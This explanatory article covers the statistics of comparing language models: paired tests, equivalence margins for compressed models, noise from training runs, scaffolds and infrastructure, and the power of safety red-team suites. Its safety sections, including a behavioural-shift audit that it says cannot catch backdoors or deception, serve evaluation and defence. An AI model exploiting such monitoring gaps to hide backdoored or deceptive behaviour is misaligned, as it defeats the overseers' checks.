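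When the same questions are hard for both models, pairing cancels that shared difficulty out of the difference between them. It cannot cancel the random variation in their answers, which is independent between models. Averaging reduces that variation, so the two remedies are much stronger together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With unpaired single answers, a gap has to reach 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging lowers that threshold to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. The minimum detectable differences are larger than these thresholds, at about 15 points with neither remedy and 3 to 6 with both.

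Prediction noise exceeded data noise in most of Wang's paired comparisons. In one, Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, to compare the progress of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors in a paired analysis, which is not significant. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. Data noise in this comparison was only about a sixth of prediction noise, so many more repeats could still help.

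Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers to each question. In an example from Miller, a model faces true-or-false questions with its chance of success spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature it always gives its likelier answer, so its chance of success on each question becomes either 0 or 1. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperatures, but averaging can remove two thirds of it at the normal temperature and none at zero.

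With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with success rates of 60% and 61% on each of 100 true-or-false questions. Repeated sampling will eventually show that the second is better. Yet if each model gave its most frequent answer instead of a single sampled one, both would score 100%. A developer therefore has to decide separately how large a difference matters and whether average accuracy is the right measure for how people will use the model.

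### When the test is too small for the formula

Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to measure how inaccurate the normal approximation is on short tests. They generated 80,000 sets of test results with known true accuracies, on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often various intervals contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

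The normal approximation's failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error formula gives zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is built for right-or-wrong data, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the results. They drew their simulated accuracies from that same uniform distribution, which favours the Bayesian method. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

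The normal approximation becomes unreliable at larger test sizes for paired comparisons than for unpaired ones, because only the discordant questions count. At 10% discordance, a 50-question test has about five of them. Suppose the newer variant wins all five. If the variants were equally good, one or the other would win all five with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so even the best possible result is not significant at the 5% level. The normal approximation gives 2.5% for the same probability, which would wrongly make the result significant. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that allows for the correlation between the models. It also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is often what a developer wants to know.

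They found the same weakness in clustered standard errors. On small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right size. Large tests have the same problem when people read the results category by category. FrontierMath, for example, has around 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. There is no fixed number of questions at which the normal approximation becomes safe. Their practical argument is that the alternatives take almost no extra effort and do no worse on large tests.

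### Finding no difference does not show equivalence

Developers often want to show that a change did no harm. For example, they may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, find no significant loss and report that quality is unaffected. But if the test set has 1,000 questions and exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of them, a significance test would miss a true loss of one percentage point in accuracy 83% of the time.

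Equivalence testing presumes that two variants differ by an important amount unless the data show otherwise. The developer first declares an equivalence margin, m, the largest difference that would be unimportant. The developer then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out that the new variant is worse by m or more and the other to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both succeed, the developer can call the variants equivalent within m. In practice this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. A developer who cares only about whether the new variant is worse can run just the first test, known as a non-inferiority test.

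With a standard error of 1.0 point, the 90% interval extends 1.64 points on either side of the measured difference. To show equivalence within a margin of two points, the measured difference must therefore be smaller than 0.36 points in either direction. Even two variants with identical true performance would meet that requirement only 28% of the time. A measured difference of one point would be neither statistically significant nor evidence of equivalence.

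Valiant's neutral category is much more lenient, because a variant that is truly worse by exactly t will still count as neutral about half the time. A variant counted as neutral may therefore be worse by t or more.

### How many questions a claim of equivalence needs

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, worked out the number of questions for the two one-sided tests from how often compressed models actually disagree with their originals. The formula is

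n = d × ( (1.645 + 0.84) / m )²

For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the median discordance rate was 14%, so a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number to 8,656.

Singh says these numbers give 80% power when the two models are truly equal, but they give only 60%. Equal models can fail the test if their measured difference is too large in either direction, and the formula's 0.84 allows a 20% chance of failure on each side. For 80% power, the chance on each side can be only 10%, so 0.84 must be replaced with 1.28, which raises every requirement by 39%.

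| Test | Median discordance | Questions in Singh's table | Questions for 80% power | Singh's figure for independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 | 7,727 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 | 2,671 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 | 7,233 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 | 7,617 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 | 7,722 |

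The correction also reverses Singh's remark that detecting a difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence at the same margin. At two points on MMLU, detection takes about 2,750 questions and certification about 3,000. Certification takes even more questions if the models differ, about 8,700 for a true loss of one point and a margin of two.

Singh stresses that the number of questions needed depends on how often the models disagree, not on how hard the test is. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions. The principle follows from the formula, but this example supports it less than it appears to. The data come from two groups of models: an archive of older community compressions, with a median discordance of 13.7%, and a set of newer releases from one vendor, with a median of 4.8%. These medians almost exactly match the MMLU and GPQA figures, so the difference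 may be due more to gentler compression than to the tests themselves. A developer would do better to measure discordance on the pair of variants being compared than to rely on a published figure.

### What similar scores conceal

The same data cover 1,707 paired comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median discordance rate, which Singh calls churn, was 12%, about five times as large. Most of the changes cancelled out because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

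In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The two models may really be equally accurate on average, but that may matter little to a user who depended on one of the 34 lost answers.

Most comparisons were inconclusive at a two-point margin. Among the older models, 4.9% passed the equivalence test, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% did neither. Among the newer ones, 17.2% passed, 6.1% showed a significant difference, and 78% did neither. Better compression made the losses smaller, but the tests still had too few questions to show that the losses were negligible.

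Singh then audited published statements that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a margin declared in advance or the question-by-question results an outsider would need to check the claim. Ten contained no number, only words such as "negligible". Five included too little information to assess numerically.

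Sample size was less of a problem. Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten rested on enough questions for a two-point margin, and the other was borderline, with 1,838 of the required 2,010. If the power were raised from 60% to 80% at the same discordance rate, that claim would fall clearly short, and some of the ten might too. Singh also had to estimate discordance from similar models, because no source reported it. The audit does not show that any of the claims is false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field. The finding about missing margins is firmer because it doesn't depend on any estimate, and without a margin no number of questions can confirm that two models are "equivalent".

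### Agent tests with few, long tasks

The tests that matter most for current AI agents have far fewer items than MMLU. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports an agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 software tasks. If two agents disagreed on 25% of those tasks, the minimum detectable difference in their success rates would be 9.3 percentage points.

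Converting a small difference in success into a time horizon can also make it look large. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

As agents improve, short tasks stop separating them, because every strong agent succeeds. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By November, METR had published an update in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the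 update added more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than the old ones.

Long tasks are expensive to add. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost over a million dollars. If the two models being compared got different results on 25% of tasks, those 50 tasks could reveal a difference of about 20 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take 785 tasks and, with two people completing each, about 50,000 hours.

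A developer who only wants to compare two variants can avoid much of that cost. Human times are needed to convert success into a time horizon, but not to find out which variant completes more tasks. Errors in those times also affect all agents alike. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model, for much the same reason that pairing works.

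Repeated runs can also help. If each variant attempts the 50 tasks ten times and data noise is a sixth of prediction noise, as in Wang's comparison of two related training runs, the minimum detectable difference falls from 20 points to about 7. If data noise is half of prediction noise, which is closer to what Wang found for different models on a mathematics test, the difference falls to about 10.5. Both cases require 500 long runs per variant, and the normal approximation behind these figures is not very reliable with only 50 tasks.

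Sampling noise still limits comparisons on a small test set when two agents each solve some of the tasks, even if the tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang accepts a sample of one as convincing when a model first solves something nobody expected it to, such as an important open problem. A pass-or-fail mark records only whether the agent succeeded after hours of work, so Wang suggests that smaller and harder tests will need to draw more information from each task.

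## Which errors remain when more questions are added?

A larger test set averages out luck in the choice of questions. It also averages out luck in the answers, because each extra question brings an extra answer. It does not reduce errors that come from luck in training, or from the prompt, software and hardware that the developer used to run the test.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose a developer trains models with two different methods and compares them on the same questions. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

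variance of the measured difference = Q/n + A/(nk) + T/r + S/c

Here n is the number of questions, k is the number of answers per question for each method, r is the number of training runs per method, and c is the number of evaluation setups. A setup is one combination of prompt wording, scoring program, agent software and computing environment. The capital letters stand for the variance that questions, answers, training runs and setups would each contribute if there were only one of each.

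Q and A correspond to Wang's data noise and prediction noise. Their relative size depends on the test. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one involving questions about simple tables of data and the other involving judgments about whether an argument is valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating questions therefore helps more on the logic task, while adding new questions helps more on the table task.

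Only more training runs reduce T. Adding questions or runs does not reduce S, because a hundred runs with the same prompt all share whatever advantage that prompt gives to one side. Reducing S requires varying the setup. An effect that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out of the difference, so S includes only effects that favour one side. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer sum with terms for combinations, such as a prompt wording that helps on some questions but not others. Those terms shrink as either questions or wordings are added.

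The table applies the shorter formula to illustrative numbers. With 1,000 questions, Q and A together give a paired standard error of 1.0 point, as in the earlier example, and A contributes 60% of their combined variance. Training luck typically moves each method's score by 1 point, and the choice of setup typically moves the difference between methods by 1 point. Each trained model answers every question once in each setup. The last two columns show the gain needed for significance at the 5% level.

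| Questions | Training runs per method | Setups | "This checkpoint is better" | "This method is better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 16,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | – | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | – | 2.0 |

Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 16,000 lowers the threshold for the method claim by only half a point, while using five training runs per method with the original 1,000 questions lowers it by more than a point.

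### A better checkpoint or a better method

The two claims in the table need different evidence. A developer who wants to know whether one checkpoint is better than another can leave out T, because both are already trained and any effect of luck in training is part of them. This comparison is enough for a release decision. Selection makes the same kind of comparison in Valiant's model, where the current hypothesis and each variant are fixed functions.

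A claim that one training method is better than another is a prediction about future training runs. For such a claim, each checkpoint is only one sample from the models its method could have produced. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay et al., 2021) argues that strong evidence ideally requires repeated trials with different data samples, starting weights and training settings, but that this is prohibitively expensive, so researchers take shortcuts.

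For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models (trained them further) to reason in Greek and found almost no gain in accuracy. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every difference they had been trying to explain.

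The reported sampling error of the 1,000-question test is ±3.4 points. If that is the usual 95% range, the standard error is about 1.7 points, compared with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training runs. Detecting the largest reported effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These run counts are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs. Assuming a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 28 points.

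The low-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so the runs differed partly in how often the model followed the answer format. Other results barely depended on the seed. All three runs produced reasoning in Greek, which the original model had not done in any of 1,000 cases. A few runs are enough to detect a change that large, but not a three-point change in accuracy.

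*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports the same pattern in image generators, based on a larger set of 25 training runs of one recipe. Retraining the model changed a standard image-quality score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from a finished model. Generating ten times as many images per model made each model's score more precise but did not change the spread between training runs.

### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

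A model's score also fluctuates during training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared this fluctuation with the effect of retraining from scratch. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter language models, ten that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data.

Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. The range of 30 normally distributed values is typically about four standard deviations, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for each checkpoint and 0.6 for the difference between two. Some of this variation may be real change in the model. But if a developer stops two runs at arbitrary steps and compares their last checkpoints, part of the difference will come from where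 each run happened to stop.

Benchmarks with noisier late checkpoints also had more noise between runs with different starting weights (R² = 0.82) and between runs with different data orders (R² = 0.86). Heineman and colleagues therefore measure noise by the spread of scores across the last few checkpoints, which requires no extra training. This works well for identifying noisy benchmarks but is less useful for estimating T, because two kinds of noise can be strongly correlated without being the same size.

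They then tested whether small models could predict which training data would be best for larger ones. Across 25 datasets, they counted how often the small models and the one-billion-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order. The ratio of the spread of scores between models to a benchmark's noise predicted this agreement well (R² = 0.63), but neither quantity did on its own. Averaging scores over the last few checkpoints raised the agreement for a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

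Larger tests were not always better. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate at predicting the ranking of datasets. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had little sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise, and small models' scores on it ranked pairs of datasets correctly only 64% of the time. A standard error based on the number of questions would leave out the checkpoint noise and overstate BoolQ's precision.

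### Luck in fine-tuning and compression

Random seeds also affect the results of fine-tuning a finished model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary question-and-answer data with no harmful content, for up to five passes, and repeated each run with five seeds. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

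One recipe scored either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, the largest gap in the study. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, since the models were sampling at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests, answer sampling has a standard error of at most 2 points, so five equally harmful models would typically span less than 5 points, rather than the 9 observed here. Most recipes varied less than this one.

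The main conclusion held when the seed changed, because fine-tuning on the human-written data substantially increased harmfulness in every case. Temperature had a smaller effect on the Llama-based models. The higher temperature gave more harmful answers on average, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model could have concluded the opposite.

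Singh ran a similar experiment on compression. GPTQ and AWQ are methods of storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits, and both use a small sample of ordinary text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the weights. Singh drew five random samples from the same collection of text, used each one to compress four models with both methods, and scored the results on two tests. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, which method scored better depended on the sample.

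For a seven-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the two methods' five-sample averages differed by 0.58 points, while GPTQ's own score ranged over 4.8 points. Reversals are common when two methods score that closely. If they were equally good, five independent comparisons would all favour the same one only one time in 16. The evidence is strongest on MMLU, where the standard deviation between calibration samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the questions. On GSM8K, with 1,000 questions, the standard deviation and standard error were about equal, and three of the five reversals occurred there.

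Averages over five calibration samples gave steadier rankings. When Singh resampled both the calibration samples and the questions, the ranking reversed in fewer than 5% of trials for six of the eight combinations. A developer who has already produced two compressed models can still compare those two directly, but a published comparison that used one calibration sample is weak evidence for preferring GPTQ or AWQ in general.

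### Prompts and scoring programs

The scoring program can affect a score more than any change to the model. In Singh's study, changing the filter that picks the final answer out of the model's text moved GSM8K accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566, even though the text was identical. Using a million questions would have made either figure very precise without showing which one was right. This was one model on one test, but similar problems have occurred elsewhere. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model in 2024 and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write.

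In one of Messing's experiments, the measured effect of prompt wording depended heavily on which wordings were included. Average MMLU accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its answers were cut off. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording to 70%.

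When another language model marks the answers, the choice of judge is also part of the setup. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to differences in how generously judges mark. Much of that variance would cancel if one judge marked both variants, but a judge that prefers one variant's style would still distort the difference between their scores.

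Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, to show what happens when evaluators ignore these errors. He computed ordinary 95% intervals using one judge with one prompt, then checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons the intervals were reasonably accurate, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the average for the one judge and prompt.

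### Agent software and computing power

A scaffold is the software around an agent's model. In coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the choice of scaffold changed the gap between two models. With a minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. With R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in DeepSWE-preview's training, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% and DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4%. The gap fell from 32 points to half a point. Each figure is an average over ten runs, so random variation in the answers cannot explain the change.

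*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety tests, with and without scaffolds. Two of the three scaffolds changed the combined score by less than two points. The third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points, partly because the copies usually did not receive the multiple-choice options. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), that scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The difference between the two models therefore changed by 35.6 points, most of which is not visible in the average over all six models.

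Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through the command line. The benchmark's published intervals account only for variation between repeated attempts at those tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing accounted for differences between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The effect of a scaffold on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If these effects are independent, the standard deviation for the difference between two models is about 5 points, so a lead measured with one scaffold would have to be nearly 10 points to be significant across scaffolds.

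The computing resources available during a test can change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. With no limit, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than with strict enforcement of the recommended limit, and failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

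Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the success rate did not change significantly because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that, they let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of software libraries and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others implement the necessary mathematics themselves. A tight memory limit therefore favours some models over others even when they all run on identical machines.

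The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, but did not measure this formally. It recommends being sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards until the setups are documented and matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's method for choosing resource limits. Version 4.0 of the benchmark produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

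Some large errors in a setup have little effect on comparisons. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks. Correcting them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking, and the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.958. The defects had lowered most agents' scores by a similar amount. Agents close together in the ranking can still change places despite such a high correlation.

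### A tolerance that covers more than the questions

In Valiant's model, the choice of conditions is the only source of error, because a hypothesis always gives the same response to the same condition and the scoring is exact. An organism with more experiences can therefore use a smaller tolerance, t, without accepting more useless mutations. A developer who likewise shrinks the tolerance as the test grows will accept more useless changes, because adding questions does not reduce the errors from training and setup.

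Suppose the developer in the illustrative table has 16,000 questions and compares two training methods using one run of each in one setup. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.25 points and a significance threshold of about 0.5. Including variation from training and setup raises the standard error to 1.75 points. A new method with no real advantage would then exceed the half-point threshold 39% of the time. If the developer added more questions and lowered the threshold to match, that figure would rise towards 50%.

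The developer can estimate the missing error from comparisons where nothing of interest has changed, for example by training the same method several times with different seeds and testing the results in several setups. The spread of the score differences shows how large a gain can appear by chance. The developer can also make a narrower claim, about two particular checkpoints in the one setup where people will use them. T and S then drop out, and the threshold is half a point. For the claim that the new training method is better, the threshold is 3.4 points.

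## Why are differences in safety harder to detect?

Safety failures are often rare, so even a long safety test may record only a few. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests and a new variant does so for 0.5%. The variant fails half as often, but the two safety scores, 99% and 99.5%, differ by only half a percentage point. On 1,000 prompts, the model would fail about ten times and the variant about five.

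### Counting failures instead of prompts

For two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂, tested on separate prompts, the number of prompts per model needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.645 is the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which suits a developer who only wants to know whether the new variant is safer. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, and a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000.

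When failures are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, and the formula for detecting a halving of the failure rate simplifies to n ≈ 37/p, where p is the higher rate. The developer therefore needs enough prompts to see about 37 failures from the worse model and 18 or 19 from the better one. If the rate is ten times lower, the difference to detect is also ten times smaller, but with the same number of prompts the chance error in percentage points is only about three times smaller.

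Whether a paired comparison helps depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If the safer variant fails only on prompts where the older model also fails, about 1,300 prompts are enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed.

Most existing safety tests have too few prompts to detect small differences in harm rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited collections of harmful requests, had 22.6% and 18.7%. When the initial harm rate was 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power to detect a halving.

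Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so these figures reflect the length of the tests more than their quality. Neither end of the range comes from a test designed to provoke harm. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests used to check whether a model refuses too often, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

The normal approximation reproduces the four figures to within two percentage points, but it overstates the chance of detection when failures are this few. With 250 prompts, the two variants are expected to fail 2.5 and 1.25 times. A test based on exact probabilities would detect this halving only about 4% of the time, or about 13% with AdvBench's 520 prompts.

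### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with no failures at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At this confidence level, a model with no failures in 520 prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the limit falls to 0.14%.

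| Failure rate | Prompts per model to detect a halving | Failure-free prompts needed to rule out this rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,700 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 37,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 371,000 | 29,956 | 95% |

Kaur uses figures like these to distinguish comparing two models from putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate, two tasks that safety reports often mix up. A test suite can be long enough to set that limit but far too short to compare two models.

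The gap between 299 and 3,700 prompts overstates the advantage, though, because 299 is enough only if the model never fails. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. To have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 1,940 prompts and can allow up to 12 failures. That is still roughly half as many prompts per model as a comparison needs, and the developer has to test only one model.

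A test with no failures is stronger evidence of safety when an unsafe model would be less likely to pass it. A model that fails on 0.5% of prompts has a 7.4% chance of passing 520 prompts without a failure, and a model that fails on 1% has a 0.54% chance. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

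Kaur correctly concludes that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. But the single failure is also evidence that the model is safer than that. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure favours the lower candidate rate by a factor of about 7. A single failure starts to count against the model only when the higher candidate rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result only below about 0.13%. If the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can, while a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't if the behaviour is rare.

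All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent and come from the distribution that matters. Safety suites often contain many versions of the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces a suite's effective size to 29% of its prompt count. Kaur also found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the suites may still be close to what real attackers write.

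### Better attacks instead of more prompts

A developer can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a week-long attempt by a team of experts to make a model produce something dangerous succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful attempt is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%.

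A high success rate is not enough by itself. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns in a row would be weaker evidence than the single failure above. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. Estimating the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

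An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run one trial, not 100.

### A test with an explicit tolerance

None of this determines how much a model's behaviour may change before anyone should object. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built that decision into the test. Their auditor compares a certified model with its current version, using only the answers that each gives. A scoring program rates every answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The hypotheses concern the distance D between the two models' distributions of scores:

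H₀: D ≤ ε  and  H₁: D > ε

Here ε is the tolerance. The test works like a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the models differ. For each prompt, a small neural network φ converts the original model's score b and the current model's score b′ into numbers between −½ and ½. The network learns from earlier prompts how to make those numbers differ as much as possible. The bettor's money is then multiplied by the betting score

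S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

D is the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind could produce. If D is at most ε, the numerator averages no more than 1 + ε, which is never greater than e^ε, so the bettor cannot expect to profit. The auditor reports a change if the bettor turns one unit into 20. Ville's inequality guarantees that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the running total. Checking an ordinary significance test after every prompt would cause many more false alarms.

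The time to detection depends on how fast the money grows. At an average compound gain of 1% per prompt, the money reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero, so any change counts. They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, fewer than 5% of 24 repeats, at most one, raised an alarm. By the rule of three, even 24 repeats without an alarm would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 12%, so the assurance that false alarms are rare comes mainly from the proof.

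They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, all of which made it more toxic. With the tolerance ε at 0.0038, the test detected all five changes every time. It detected them less often as ε approached each model's actual distance. In two settings where ε was above the estimated distance, 3 of 24 runs still raised an alarm. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that figure is for exactly three alarms. For three or more, it is 11.6%. Chance or an error in the estimated distance could explain the alarms.

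The method is less suited to rare failures. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, the other 999 add no evidence of a difference. Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. The test also needs a program that can score the behaviour, and such a program is difficult to write for deception. Because D measures change in either direction, the test would also flag a model that became less toxic.

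### Acceptable change and distinguishable change

Valiant's tolerance, t, can shrink as experiences accumulate, because it depends on what selection can distinguish from chance. The tolerance ε is how much change the auditor will accept, so having more data doesn't justify reducing it.

A developer needs to know both the largest acceptable rise in the failure rate and the smallest rise the test can detect. Setting a limit of 0.1 points is of little use if the test can only detect rises of at least a full point.

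Choosing ε is harder than calculating t because it requires a judgment about harm. Richter and colleagues avoided that judgment by measuring variation that already existed. Their tolerance of 0.0038 was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. For translation, they used 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. This is a sensible way to avoid alarms about trivial changes, but it does not show that a change of that size is harmless.

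### Which mistake costs more

A conventional significance test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed. If a developer releases a new variant unless it is significantly worse than the earlier model, a short test makes release more likely because it detects fewer regressions.
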